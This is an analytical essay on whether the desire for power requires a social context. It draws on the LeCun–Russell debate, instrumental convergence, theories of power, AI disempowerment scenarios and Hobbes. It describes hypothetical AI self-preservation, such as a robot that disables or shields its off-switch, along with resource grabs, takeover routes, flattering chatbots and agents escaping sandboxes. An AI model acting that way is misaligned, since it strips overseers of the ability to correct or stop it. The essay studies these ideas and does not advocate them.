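# Whether the desire for power requires a social context, and what this means for AI motives

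## The question and three ways to read it

In discussions of AI risk, "power-seeking" means behaviour by which a system gains resources, influence or protection from interference. Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable systems would seek power if nobody intended them to. Some think the desire for power is a trait of social animals, whose ancestors lived among rivals and allies of their own kind, and that machines would lack it because they have no such past. Others think a capable machine would seek power as a means, without any liking for it, because money, energy, computing capacity and freedom from interruption help with almost any task.

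### The exchange of 2019

The two views were debated in public on 26 September 2019, just after the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. *Don't Fear the Terminator* defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence supplies the means and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built a survival instinct into even the simplest nervous systems. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors to rise above others and reproduce, which is why people now conflate it with dominance. Zador and LeCun compared intelligence to horns, which are useful in a fight over rank but don't create the wish for rank. AI systems never went through natural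 selection and their builders choose their goals, so Zador and LeCun expected them to have no survival instinct and no impulse to dominate. They also cited elephants and orangutans as clever animals in which dominance is often weak or absent.

The fact that evolution gave animals a survival instinct does not rule out other ways a machine could acquire a reason to survive. Zador and LeCun's argument needs the further premise that there are no other ways, and their critics directly disputed that premise.

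LeCun had posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of the thread under his post. Elliot Olds, a commenter, wrote that people who worry about AI regard power and survival as instrumental goals, which an agent wants because they serve another goal, rather than final goals, which it wants for their own sake. Olds said that a generally intelligent system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market will resist being shut down and try to become more powerful, because both help it make money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the point mathematically with a toy decision problem in which a robot that wants only to fetch coffee does best by disabling a person who might switch it off. He wrote that the robot has "no desire for power, no built-in emotions, no built-in survival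 instinct".

LeCun knew the argument, and at first he objected only that nobody would build such a robot, without disputing the logic. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he wrote, it no longer has an interest in its own survival, and its owner can turn it off. He argued that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and only an incompetent one would leave no way to add safeguards later, as people do for one another through education and law. If all that failed, people could still attack the machine's body, and a second machine built only to neutralise it would win, given similar computing resources. These replies are all about prevention, and they would make sense if Russell were right about the motive, since safeguards are only worth adding if there is a danger.

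Zador questioned whether disabling the human is optimal. He argued that a robot that was not omnipotent would risk retaliation, perhaps from protector robots at least as well armed, while an omnipotent one would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that the plan is optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that one of the outcomes he wants to avoid is a robot that nobody can ever switch off. The force field would injure nobody and require no hostility, but it would take away everyone's option of switching the robot off.

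Only one of LeCun's remarks directly concerned the motive. He wrote that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and gave as evidence that orangutans, which are not social, do not dominate. He therefore accepts that instrumental reasons exist and makes an empirical claim about their strength, but one animal species is weak evidence for a conclusion about machines.

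The thread then moved from motives to engineering. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines out of line with human values. Russell replied that engineers do it all the time, because they give a system a fixed objective and then make it better at reaching that objective. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, Russell said this supported his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, saying that societies always correct incentives when bad effects emerge. He also pointed out that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers trained each system in advance, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. That description was fair in 2019 but is much less accurate now that companies run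 agents that plan and act over long periods.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. Perhaps, he suggested, LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. If Bengio is right, a machine's lack of the instinct is not enough to settle the disagreement.

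### What LeCun has said since

In later posts, LeCun emphasised social life more than evolution in general. "Humans are hardwired by evolution to be a social species with hierarchical structure," he wrote in a post that Futurism quoted in *Yann Thoughts*. He included drives to dominate and to submit in that structure, and expected AI assistants to have only the drive to submit. In another post, which The Decoder covered in *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he supported the same argument with the example of human organisations, where the smartest person is often not the boss. He also wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate, but that orangutans do not because they are not a social species.

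The argument in the posts differs from the one in the 2019 article. In the article, the impulse to dominate comes from the survival instinct, which every evolved animal has. In the posts, it comes from living in a social hierarchy, so an animal without one can evolve and want to survive but have no wish to dominate. The difference matters for AI because no AI system has evolved as animals did, but engineers can certainly train one among other agents, or on what humans, a hierarchical species, have written.

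By August 2025 LeCun was describing what should replace animal instinct in AI. In a LinkedIn post that TechSpot quoted in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, he proposed building AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He thought submission to humans and empathy were the two imperative guardrails. This proposal is in some tension with the claim that machines will not want to dominate in the first place. The most likely way to reconcile them is that the guardrails are meant to prevent harm done in pursuit of some other objective, which was Russell's worry.

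LeCun held the same view in 2026. At a conference in India in February, according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he said that humans desire domination because we are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would have this desire only "if we hardwire it into them". In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he likened future AI to a staff of research assistants who may be better at the work than the scientists they serve, while "we will still be their boss". On 1 October, Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he blamed the year's incidents with AI agents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, on leaks in the sandboxes, the closed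 environments that should have contained the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". This is a relevant reply to talk of rebellious machines, but it does not answer Russell, whose argument needs only an agent that pursues the goal it was given.

### Power to, power over and the dominance drive

Much of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from two senses of the word "power". *Power to* is the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not other agents are involved. A castaway who builds a boat, for example, gains the power to leave the island. *Power over* is the ability of one agent to determine what another does or which options it has, as a jailer can with a prisoner. The same act often yields both. Zador's force field gives the robot the power to go on working and power over anyone who would like to stop it.

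A *dominance drive* is a final desire to rank above other agents or to control them. LeCun denies that machines would have this drive, and neither Olds nor Russell claims that they would. Olds and Russell claim that an agent without the drive could still have reasons to act in ways that leave the agent in control.

The word "non-social" also tends to blur the difference between two kinds of agent. A *non-social agent* has no final goals about other agents' rank, regard or submission, though it may share a world with them. Russell's coffee robot is non-social because its goal is to get coffee, even though there is a person nearby. A *solitary agent* is the only agent in its world. Orangutans are not solitary in this sense, however much time they spend alone. Zador and LeCun themselves noted that males sometimes fight for access to females.

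### Instrumental convergence as Omohundro and Bostrom stated it

Olds and Russell drew on an argument that was then about ten years old. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to understand and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro assumed little about these systems. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and said that he did not care what the goal was or how engineers had built the system.

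His running example was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so by its own values it should prevent that. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, so it should acquire more of them, and nothing in a goal about chess makes it care whom it hurts in the process. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a later summary, states the point about resources as a conditional. If the goal is good chess, and more resources help with playing better chess, then the system should try to get more resources. This conditional doesn't cover cases where more resources would not help.

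In Omohundro's account, rivals can speed up the process that leads to the drives, but the process can also run without them. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and a rival who notices can profit from the flaw. Markets and natural selection therefore push agents to fix such inconsistencies, but only those that some competitor already exploits. Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would look for every flaw it might have, even without a competitor to prompt it.

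In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, named the idea *instrumental convergence* and gave it the wording that most later writers use. He called some instrumental values convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that people with very different aims fill out tax returns because failing to do so brings trouble, not because they have a drive to do it.

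Bostrom and LeCun hardly differ on where a dominance drive comes from. Bostrom held that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, which is close to the point about horns. He thought that an intelligent social species might well feel loyalty to its group, resentment of free-riders and concern for reputation, and that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. They disagree about what follows from this. Bostrom called it "entirely unwarranted" to think that a superintelligence without a "competitive social world" around it would be content with modest resources. He even allowed that the presence of other agents might weaken the reasons to acquire resources, since strong competitors may already have taken whatever was worth having.

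Neither Omohundro's drives nor Bostrom's five categories list power over others separately. Resources, technology, cognition and survival are forms of power to do things, or ways of keeping that power. Bostrom derived control over people from the further argument that in many situations an agent would also have reason to eliminate threats to itself, and that humans may be such a threat. Whether that argument holds is a separate question from whether resources are useful.

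### Three claims in one sentence

"The desire for power requires a social context" can mean three things. The *conceptual claim* is that power is *relational*, meaning that it exists only between agents, so a solitary agent could not have any. The *claim about origin* is that only a social history produces the desire. LeCun's later statements make this claim about power in the sense of dominance. The *claim about circumstances* is that reasons to seek power arise only when others are present, whatever the agent's history. Bostrom rejects this claim outright. Russell's coffee problem is not a counterexample to it, because the problem involves a person.

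Different evidence bears on each claim. Observing apes may help explain where the desire for power comes from, but it cannot show what a machine alone in its world would have reason to do. A proof that such a machine has reason to gather resources would not show that any actual system wants them, because an agent can have a reason and fail to act on it.

An example shows that each claim could be true while the other two are false. A machine exists in a world with no other agents, and no other agent had a part in making it. Its one final goal is to keep a greenhouse warm.

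If "power" means only power over other agents, the machine can have none while it is alone, so the conceptual claim is true. But the machine plans to build a helper. It already has a reason to fit that helper with a switch that only the machine controls, and it wants to do so. The reason and the desire both exist before any other agent does, so the claims about origin and circumstances are false.

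If "power" now means power to, the machine can have it by itself. A larger store of fuel would carry the greenhouse through a hard winter, so the machine has a reason to gain power even when alone. But it follows a fixed heating routine and never forms a desire for power. If such desires arise only in creatures that grew up among rivals, the claim about origin is true, but the conceptual claim and the claim about circumstances are false.

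In the final case, "power" still means "power to", but the greenhouse machine can plan, and its fuel comes from a spring that yields as much as one machine can use. While it is alone, it gains nothing by controlling more. Then a second machine starts drawing on the spring, and there is no longer enough for both. The greenhouse machine works out that it should control the valve, and it wants to, although it has never met another agent before. In this case the claim about circumstances is true, but the machine had power before the second one arrived, and no social history produced its desire for more.

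## Whether power exists only between people

Political theorists disagree about whether power can exist without more than one person. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) describes two rival traditions. One treats power as a relation between an agent and outcomes, so anyone who can make things happen has some. The other treats it as an unequal relation between agents, so a person can only have power over someone else. The conceptual claim that a solitary agent cannot have power is false under the first definition and true by definition under the second.

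A simple case helps to compare the accounts. A castaway lives alone on an island whose only stream nearly dries up every summer. He builds a dam with a gate, and now has enough water all year for himself and his vegetables. Some years later a second castaway comes ashore and settles downstream. In winter there is plenty of water for both. In summer the neighbour has water only when the first castaway opens the gate, although the dam hasn't changed since he lived alone.

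### Power as a relation

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship will be able to "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on (translation quoted in *The four dimensions of power*, 2020). By this definition, the castaway has no power while he is alone. Drought gets in his way, but he has no social relationship with it. Once the neighbour arrives, whether the castaway has power depends on who would win a dispute. If he could keep the gate shut against the neighbour's wishes, he has power even if the neighbour never objects, because the definition concerns what would probably happen. If the neighbour is stronger and could pull the dam apart, the castaway has little power, however good his dam is.

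The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) treats this definition as closely related to Weber's, but Dahl's requires no clash of wills. If the neighbour brings firewood every week in exchange for water, and would not otherwise do so, the castaway has power over him, even if both are happy with the bargain.

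Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, argued in 1974 that Dahl and his critics shared the idea that exercising power over people means affecting them against their interests. By that standard, the castaway exercises power as soon as the neighbour's crops fail, even if he never asks for firewood. If he used the gate only in ways that benefited the neighbour, he would not be exercising power. Lukes later dropped the condition about interests. In a 2025 preface to a new edition of his book *Power: A Radical View*, published by Circus Bazaar, he describes social power as the capacity to secure other people's compliance, whether or not it is good for them.

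Lukes distinguishes three dimensions of this power. In the first, the castaway might win an open quarrel about the gate. In the second, he might keep the gate from being discussed at all. In the third, the neighbour might come to believe that the water rightly belongs to whoever built the dam, and so never want to quarrel. All three need a second person, and the third needs one whose beliefs the castaway can influence.

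The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the word "capacity" for the ability to modify, use, consume or destroy things, and kept "power" for relations between individuals or groups (passages translated in Ayala, 2026, *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*). He thought that exercising power means structuring the range of actions open to other people, who must therefore be free to act in more than one way. The lone castaway thus has a capacity over the stream. After the neighbour arrives, the dam also gives the castaway power, because it changes what the neighbour can do in summer. The neighbour can still barter, beg, dig a well or attack the dam.

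Under Foucault's condition, the power relation would end if the castaway chained the neighbour up and used him as a tool, leaving him no choices. Ayala notes other writers' objection that this leaves out colonisation and the domination of women, where the people subject to power may have very little freedom. Foucault's definition would be a poor one to use for AI takeover, since the most complete control of humans would not count as power over them.

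The political philosopher Hannah Arendt also thought that power needs more than one person, but she defined it as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert", rather than as power over others. She wrote that it "springs up between men when they act together and vanishes the moment they disperse", and distinguished it from strength, force, violence and authority. The castaway who lifts stones by himself has strength, but even when he holds back his neighbour's water, he has no power in Arendt's sense. If the two rebuild the dam together and agree on when to open it, they have power jointly. Arendt's account therefore supports the conceptual claim that power exists only between people, but not the idea that power is always domination.

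### Whether the parties must be human

Weber's and Dahl's accounts of power require a second agent. Foucault's also seems to require that this agent be human, and Ayala objects to this restriction. Foucault taught that distinctions like the one between persons and things have a history and often serve somebody's interests, yet he took this one for granted. Ayala compares excluding non-humans from power relations to prejudice in favour of one's own species, and argues that the exclusion is itself an exercise of power.

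Foucault studied power by looking for resistance, so Ayala looks for resistance in machines. He finds it in what he calls "oblique generativity", the tendency of generative AI to produce outputs beyond what the user asked for. This is weak evidence of resistance, because a flooding stream also does things the castaway did not ask for, and nobody would call that a power relation. Foucault's own test is more useful here. Under that test, the other party must have several courses of action open to it, and a machine that chooses among plans could pass without being human.

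Lukes disagrees in the Circus Bazaar preface, where he writes that we attribute social power to agents, individual or collective, and not to machines or algorithms, because we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power serves their interests. He also cites the argument that large AI models are a cultural technology, like print or the library, and cannot develop goals of their own and act on them. This argument is about whether current AI systems are agents. If a system did have goals and acted on them, Lukes's definition would not rule out that it could secure people's compliance.

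### Power as an ability

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person's power is his "present means" to obtain "some future apparent Good". By this definition, a castaway who builds a dam to store water has power from the day he finishes it, even if he is alone. A neighbour's arrival may give him further means, since he can then exchange water for labour.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a similar definition in *Power* (1938). He called power "the production of intended effects" and divided it into power over human beings and power over dead matter and non-human life. The lone castaway has power over matter, and he gains power over a human being when he starts to use the gate to influence the neighbour. If he doesn't know that anyone lives downstream, he doesn't intend the neighbour's crops to fail, so their failure is not part of his power by Russell's definition, though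 it is by Lukes's 1974 definition.

The political theorist Peter Morriss defines power as the capacity to effect outcomes, which includes abilities an agent never uses. The castaway can flood the valley by opening the gate all at once. He has that power even if he never wants to use it, and he had it before anyone lived in the valley.

Hanna Pitkin, another political theorist, supported this way of thinking with the history of the word. "Power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". She accepted that *power over* people is real, but thought it was a different meaning of the word from *power to*, and that it is a mistake to look for a theory that combines them. Power over someone involves another person, but someone may have the power to accomplish a thing alone.

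### Whether the two can be separated

Other theorists have tried to combine the two meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lukes in his later work and the philosopher Amy Allen treat power over others as one kind of power to do things, namely the ability to impose one's will. This fits the castaway well, because controlling the neighbour's water is one more thing the dam lets him do.

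Pamela Pansardi, a political theorist, made the more radical argument that power over and power to are aspects of a single thing, social power. Theorists usually separate them by saying that power over is a relation and power to is an ability, but Pansardi said that power to depends on social relations as well. For example, once the neighbour has arrived on the island, the castaway can store water through the summer only if the neighbour leaves the dam alone, whether out of fear, goodwill or habit. His ability to water his vegetables therefore depends on his relationship with the neighbour. Morriss defended the distinction in reply, and *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017), a review of the exchange, judged the debate inconclusive.

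Ability and control are different things, because one can change while the other stays the same. This holds even though Pansardi is right that in company most abilities depend on what other people do or refrain from doing. When the neighbour arrived, the castaway could store as much water as before, but he gained a great deal of power over another person. If the neighbour instead had his own spring and the castaway dug better channels for his vegetables, the castaway could grow more food, but his power over the neighbour would not change. Pansardi could answer that her subject is social power and that a lone castaway falls outside it, but then her argument would not support the claim that a solitary agent lacks power of every kind.

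Abizadeh divides social power more finely. He analyses it as an agent's capacity, within a given social structure, to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Either group may be empty, so an agent can have social power that rests entirely on help (*power-with*) or social power that prevails against opposition (*power-despite-resistance*). He argues that many theorists since Weber think all social power is power over someone because they confuse power despite resistance with power over others.

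On the island, overcoming resistance and directing another person's behaviour can occur separately. Suppose the neighbour removes stones from the dam every night and the castaway replaces them every morning. The castaway keeps his reservoir despite resistance, but he has not got the neighbour to do what he wants. Now suppose the neighbour admires the castaway and gladly does whatever he suggests. The castaway then directs the neighbour's behaviour without meeting any resistance. A machine might direct its users' behaviour in the same way, and anyone who looked only for conflict would miss it.

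The scheme has places for people who help and people who resist. A neighbour who has not yet noticed that the stream is low does neither, although the dam is already changing his life. *Partners and Patients* (Kolodny 2023), a reply, proposes a revision of the scheme. The word "patients", in the old sense of people who are acted upon, suits such a neighbour.

### How much of this is about a word

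While the castaway is alone, Hobbes, Bertrand Russell and Morriss would say that he has power, and Weber, Dahl, Foucault and Arendt would say that he has none. They could still agree on every fact about the island, including that he can water his vegetables in August and that nobody else is affected. Lukes accepts both uses of the word. In the Circus Bazaar preface he writes that power at its "thinnest" is the capacity of some source to produce effects, as in horse power or electric power, and that power interests us in social life when it secures compliance.

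Once the neighbour arrives, some of the disagreements are about facts. The castaway's power in Weber's sense depends on whether he could defend the dam, and his power in Dahl's sense depends on how badly the neighbour needs the water and what the neighbour would do to get it. Other disagreements are about what is worth studying. Lukes objected in 1974 that defining power as an ability hides the conflict that makes power important, and he later argued that definitions of power can help preserve or challenge existing power structures. These are good reasons for political scientists to reserve the word for relations between people, but they don't affect what a solitary agent would have reason to do.

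The claim that power exists only between people is true on some established definitions, but it can't settle the argument about AI. Omohundro and Bostrom could drop the word "power" and write that a machine with almost any goal has reason to acquire energy and materials and to avoid interruption, and their argument would be just as strong. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reads instrumental convergence as a claim about the power to achieve things in the world. Some people who think AI cannot want power because power is social are in effect answering a different question. Those who infer directly from a machine's need for resources that it would rule over humans make the opposite mistake.

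### Whether power is positional

Even if a solitary agent can have power, the value of that power may change when others arrive. A *positional good* is worth more or less to its holder depending on how much of it others have. If power is always positional, each agent in a world with several has a reason to want the others to have less power.

Hobbes seems to have thought in 1640 that power exists only between people. In *The Elements of Law*, written eleven years before *Leviathan*, he called power simply "the excesse of the Power of one above that of another". His reason was that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, and that equal powers in opposition destroy each other. Abizadeh finds it pleasantly ironic that both traditions began with Hobbes.

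His reason is easy to follow with numbers. Suppose the castaway can add twelve stones a day to the dam and the hostile neighbour can remove ten. The dam grows by two stones a day. If each of them becomes able to move five more stones, the castaway adds seventeen and the neighbour removes fifteen, and the dam still grows by two. The castaway's extra strength has gained him nothing. If he were alone, or if the neighbour left the dam alone, the same improvement would give him five more stones every day. Hobbes's remark of 1640 therefore holds for powers that oppose each other, and his own argument gives no reason to extend it further. (Why people so often set their powers against each other is a separate question, and Hobbes had an answer to it.)

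The economist Fred Hirsch made the term "positional good" familiar in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he discussed goods that economic growth cannot supply to everyone, such as a house in an unspoilt place or a job at the top of an organisation. He observed that if everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Hirsch used the term for goods that are scarce or lose value through crowding, as well as for those that depend on rank. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift used it more narrowly in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), calling a good positional if its value to someone depends on how much of it that person has compared with others. Education is partly positional, because a degree helps someone get a job only if it puts them ahead of other applicants, though what they learned may be worth having anyway.

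Brighouse and Swift pointed out that if the worth of a good depends on relative standing, someone can become better off when others lose some of it, even if nobody receives what they lose. This matters for power because an agent that values such a good purely as a means has a reason to weaken its rivals, even if it does not enjoy ranking above them.

Votes are clearly positional, meaning that their value depends on how many other people hold. Someone with ten of fifteen votes can decide every question. If the other side's votes rise from five to fifteen and the other side votes together, those ten votes decide nothing. Weapons are positional when their owners use them against one another. A rifle gives its owner less advantage in a feud once the neighbour has one too, but it is still just as useful for hunting.

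Health and knowledge are not positional in most of their uses. The castaway's good health lets him work and enjoy his life, and a healthy neighbour takes none of that away. His knowledge of how to build a dam stays just as useful when the neighbour learns it, and the neighbour may even find a better way to seal the leaks. But a healthy runner has an advantage only over less healthy ones, and knowledge of an enemy's plans can become worthless when the enemy finds out about it. Whether power is positional therefore depends less on the kind of good than on whether using it successfully means prevailing over someone else. Computing capacity is positional for an AI system that uses it to outbid rival traders, but not for one that uses it to check a proof.

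Scarcity can also set people against each other when the good is not positional. A litre of water satisfies the castaway's thirst however much his neighbour has. But in August, when water is scarce, every litre he keeps is one his neighbour doesn't get. He gains nothing from the neighbour's thirst itself, and would have no reason to mind the neighbour using a second stream if one appeared. If he wanted the water to outrank his neighbour, a second stream would not help.

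The political theorist Iris Marion Young would object to treating power as a good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that power is a relation that exists only in action, so people cannot own it or distribute it like money. Her objection works well for power over others. A year of steady rain would end the castaway's hold on his neighbour, even though the castaway would still own the dam. The objection works less well for the power to do things, because much of that power consists in owning tools and supplies.

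### What it would mean for AI to disempower people

Bales applies the distinction between power to do things and power over others to AI takeover. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. One quick argument that they would assumes that power has a "dual nature", meaning that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. Bales thinks this is true of power over others but not of power to do things. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich, and so able to do more, while the patients she cures can also do more. Since the case for AI power-seeking is about power to do things, the quick argument fails because it uses "power" in two senses.

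Bales perhaps concedes slightly too much when he says that *power over* has a dual nature. But he also borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players without disempowering them. Only illegitimate power over people, which Bales calls *domination*, always comes at their expense.

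Domination is one of three ways Bales thinks AI could disempower humanity. Another is *incapacitation*, in which people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can no longer get food or shelter or form relationships. The third is *disenfranchisement*, in which humans lose their influence over the course of civilisation. These can occur separately. He imagines AI systems that control the rest of the galaxy but leave most of the Earth's resources to humans. People on Earth might then live very well but have no say in most of what happens.

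An AI system with no interest in ruling might still seek power over humans, to use their labour or to keep them from interfering. Bales points out that these motives apply only within a fairly narrow range of ability, which he calls a "Goldilocks zone". A system below that range cannot control people, and one above it may have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. The system might also do better by trading with people than by using force, because force invites retaliation and humans would have their own AI systems to help them resist.

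Resources provide another route that does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. A system that wanted enough energy and land could leave people without what they need to live, even if they were no use to it and no threat. The castaway can incapacitate his neighbour in the same way, without ever telling him to do anything, just by wanting a bigger vegetable patch and keeping the gate shut all summer.

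How far this would go depends on what Bales calls the scope of a system's goals. A system asked for advice on one stock trade in the next minute has little use for vast resources, while one told to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more. He considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have goals this broad, though he notes that many systems with modest goals might together take a great deal, as locusts do. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He concludes that radical disempowerment follows fairly readily from the strong assumptions of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

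A referee of Bales's paper raised an objection that would make social life necessary for having goals at all. It draws on the philosopher John Haugeland's idea that a machine must "give a damn" about something before it can be goal-driven. If giving a damn requires a body and a place in a social world, and AI systems can have neither, then they have no goals for power to serve. Bales thinks this should shift our views somewhat but is not decisive. He replies that engineers might one day build machines that do give a damn, and that a system may be goal-driven in the sense that matters for takeover without caring in Haugeland's sense. The second reply seems stronger. If a trading system reliably chooses whatever makes the most money, people who stand in its way face the same problem whether or not it cares about money.

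*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the social-theory journal Thesis Eleven, defines power-seeking without reference to wanting. It follows the sociologist Bruno Latour, who treated objects as well as people as actors in social life. The article defines power as an ability to act, to affect things strongly, or to control others. Any kind of actor, even a missile or a warship, can seek power in this sense. It does so if it tends to extend what it now does in ways that would increase its abilities or its control over others.

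This definition combines "power to" and "power over", which makes it hard to apply to questions about motives. When one country's missiles lead another to build more, the governments' fears and plans explain the arms race, and saying that the missiles seek power adds little. The article's main example, the chatbot, is more informative. Chatbots improve with more data and computing capacity, and their growth depends partly on people continuing to use them. A chatbot that flatters and defers to its users encourages them to confide in it and rely on it, which yields more data and more use. The companies that build and sell chatbots have obvious reasons to want this, so the chatbot's behavior is not evidence that it wants anything. But the example does raise a problem for LeCun's expectation that AI assistants will be safe because their only drive will be to submit, since a deferential chatbot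 can gain influence over people by doing what they ask.

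## Hobbes and Rousseau on why people want power

Thomas Hobbes thought that people use their power against each other largely because they want to stay alive and keep what they have. About a century later, Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied that Hobbes had described people whom society had already changed, and that a human living alone in a forest would not want to rule anyone. Rousseau's reply is an early version of the claim about origin, that only a social history produces the desire for power.

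### Power after power

Hobbes explained the desire for power in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* ("Of the Difference of Manners" in the Standard Ebooks edition). He first argued that no greatest good could satisfy a person for life. People who get what they want then want something else, and someone whose desires had ended could no more live than someone whose senses had stopped. He concluded that happiness is a continual progress from one desire to the next.

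People also know that they will have more desires later. Hobbes argued that they want to "assure forever the way of" their future desire, not just to enjoy a thing for an instant. Someone who has eaten today also wants to be sure of eating next winter. Since Hobbes defined power as present means to a future good, anyone who wants a secure future already has a reason to want power.

From this he inferred that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He explained that a person cannot secure the means to live well that he already has without acquiring more. Power is an instrumental good in this argument, and modest people need it too. Hobbes wrote that the cause is "not always" a hope for greater pleasure or an inability to be content with moderate power, which leaves room for people who do want more than they need. He returned to them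 two chapters later.

Chapter 11 doesn't fully explain why keeping what one has should require getting more. Bad luck could be one reason, but rivals better explain a desire for power that ends only in death. While the castaway with the dam is still alone, he may build it higher for fear that his reservoir won't last through a very dry year. Once it holds enough for the worst drought he can expect, he gains nothing by adding to it. A hostile neighbour removes that limit, because each of them then needs more strength whenever the other gains some. Hobbes's own example was kings, who have more power than anyone and still work to secure it, with laws at home and wars abroad.

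Some summaries of Hobbes change the desire he described. An introductory text, *Thomas Hobbes*, describes a "restless desire of power over others". Hobbes's sentence in chapter 11 doesn't mention others, and the reason he gave for the desire concerns the means to live well. He did write in chapter 17 that people naturally love "Dominion over others", but the argument of chapter 11 would also hold for someone who had no such love.

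Hobbes's argument would also work for someone unselfish. A parent who wants to feed her children next winter has as much reason to store grain and guard it as a miser does. Scholars used to read Hobbes as basing his moral theory on psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately act only for their own benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, most now reject that reading, though nobody has yet made a fully systematic study of his moral psychology.

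### The three causes of quarrel

Hobbes brought in other people in chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* (also in the Standard Ebooks edition). He started from the claim that people are equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. People with similar abilities also have similar hopes, and when two of them want something they can't both have, they become enemies. Hobbes called this cause of quarrel *competition*. It requires only a rival and something scarce, and neither person has to care what the other thinks of him.

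*Diffidence*, which in Hobbes's English meant distrust, requires another agent who might attack. It leads people to want power over others for safety alone. Someone who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to join forces and take it, and perhaps his life or liberty as well. The invader then faces the same danger from the next one. Hobbes thought the most reasonable defence is to strike early and master as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until one sees "no other power great enough to endanger him".

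Hobbes added that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires. Others would be glad to live within modest bounds, but they would not last long if they only defended themselves, so they have to expand too. If everybody is trying to conquer everybody else, most of them might be doing it out of fear of a few, though an observer might conclude that they all love power.

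*Glory* is the desire for other people's esteem. Hobbes wrote that every man wants his companion to value him as highly as he values himself. A man who is shown contempt tries to force more respect from the offender by hurting him, and from everyone else by the example. This is why people fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Earlier in the chapter, Hobbes wrote that almost everyone thinks he is wiser than nearly everyone else. If so, people can't all get the esteem they demand, however much food and land there is.

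Only glory is a social desire, in the sense that its object is another person's opinion. In competition and diffidence, people defeat others as a means to something else, such as getting a field or staying alive. Behaviour doesn't always reveal a person's motive, because a good reputation is also useful. In chapter 11 Hobbes noted that people follow men with a military reputation for protection against others. A man who avenges an insult may want respect for its own sake, or he may want followers and fewer attacks.

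Readers of Hobbes differ on how much weight to give to glory. Great Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of Hobbes* says that only the vain and the proud want to be recognised as superior. That fits Hobbes's remark about those who enjoy conquest, though he thought that everyone wants others to value him as highly as he values himself. An essay published by Classics of Strategy argues that Hobbes excused violence and fraud in self-defence but not for glory, and considered the love of glory the greatest evil. Chapter 13 offers considerable support for this second reading, because moderate people would have much less to fear if nobody enjoyed conquest.

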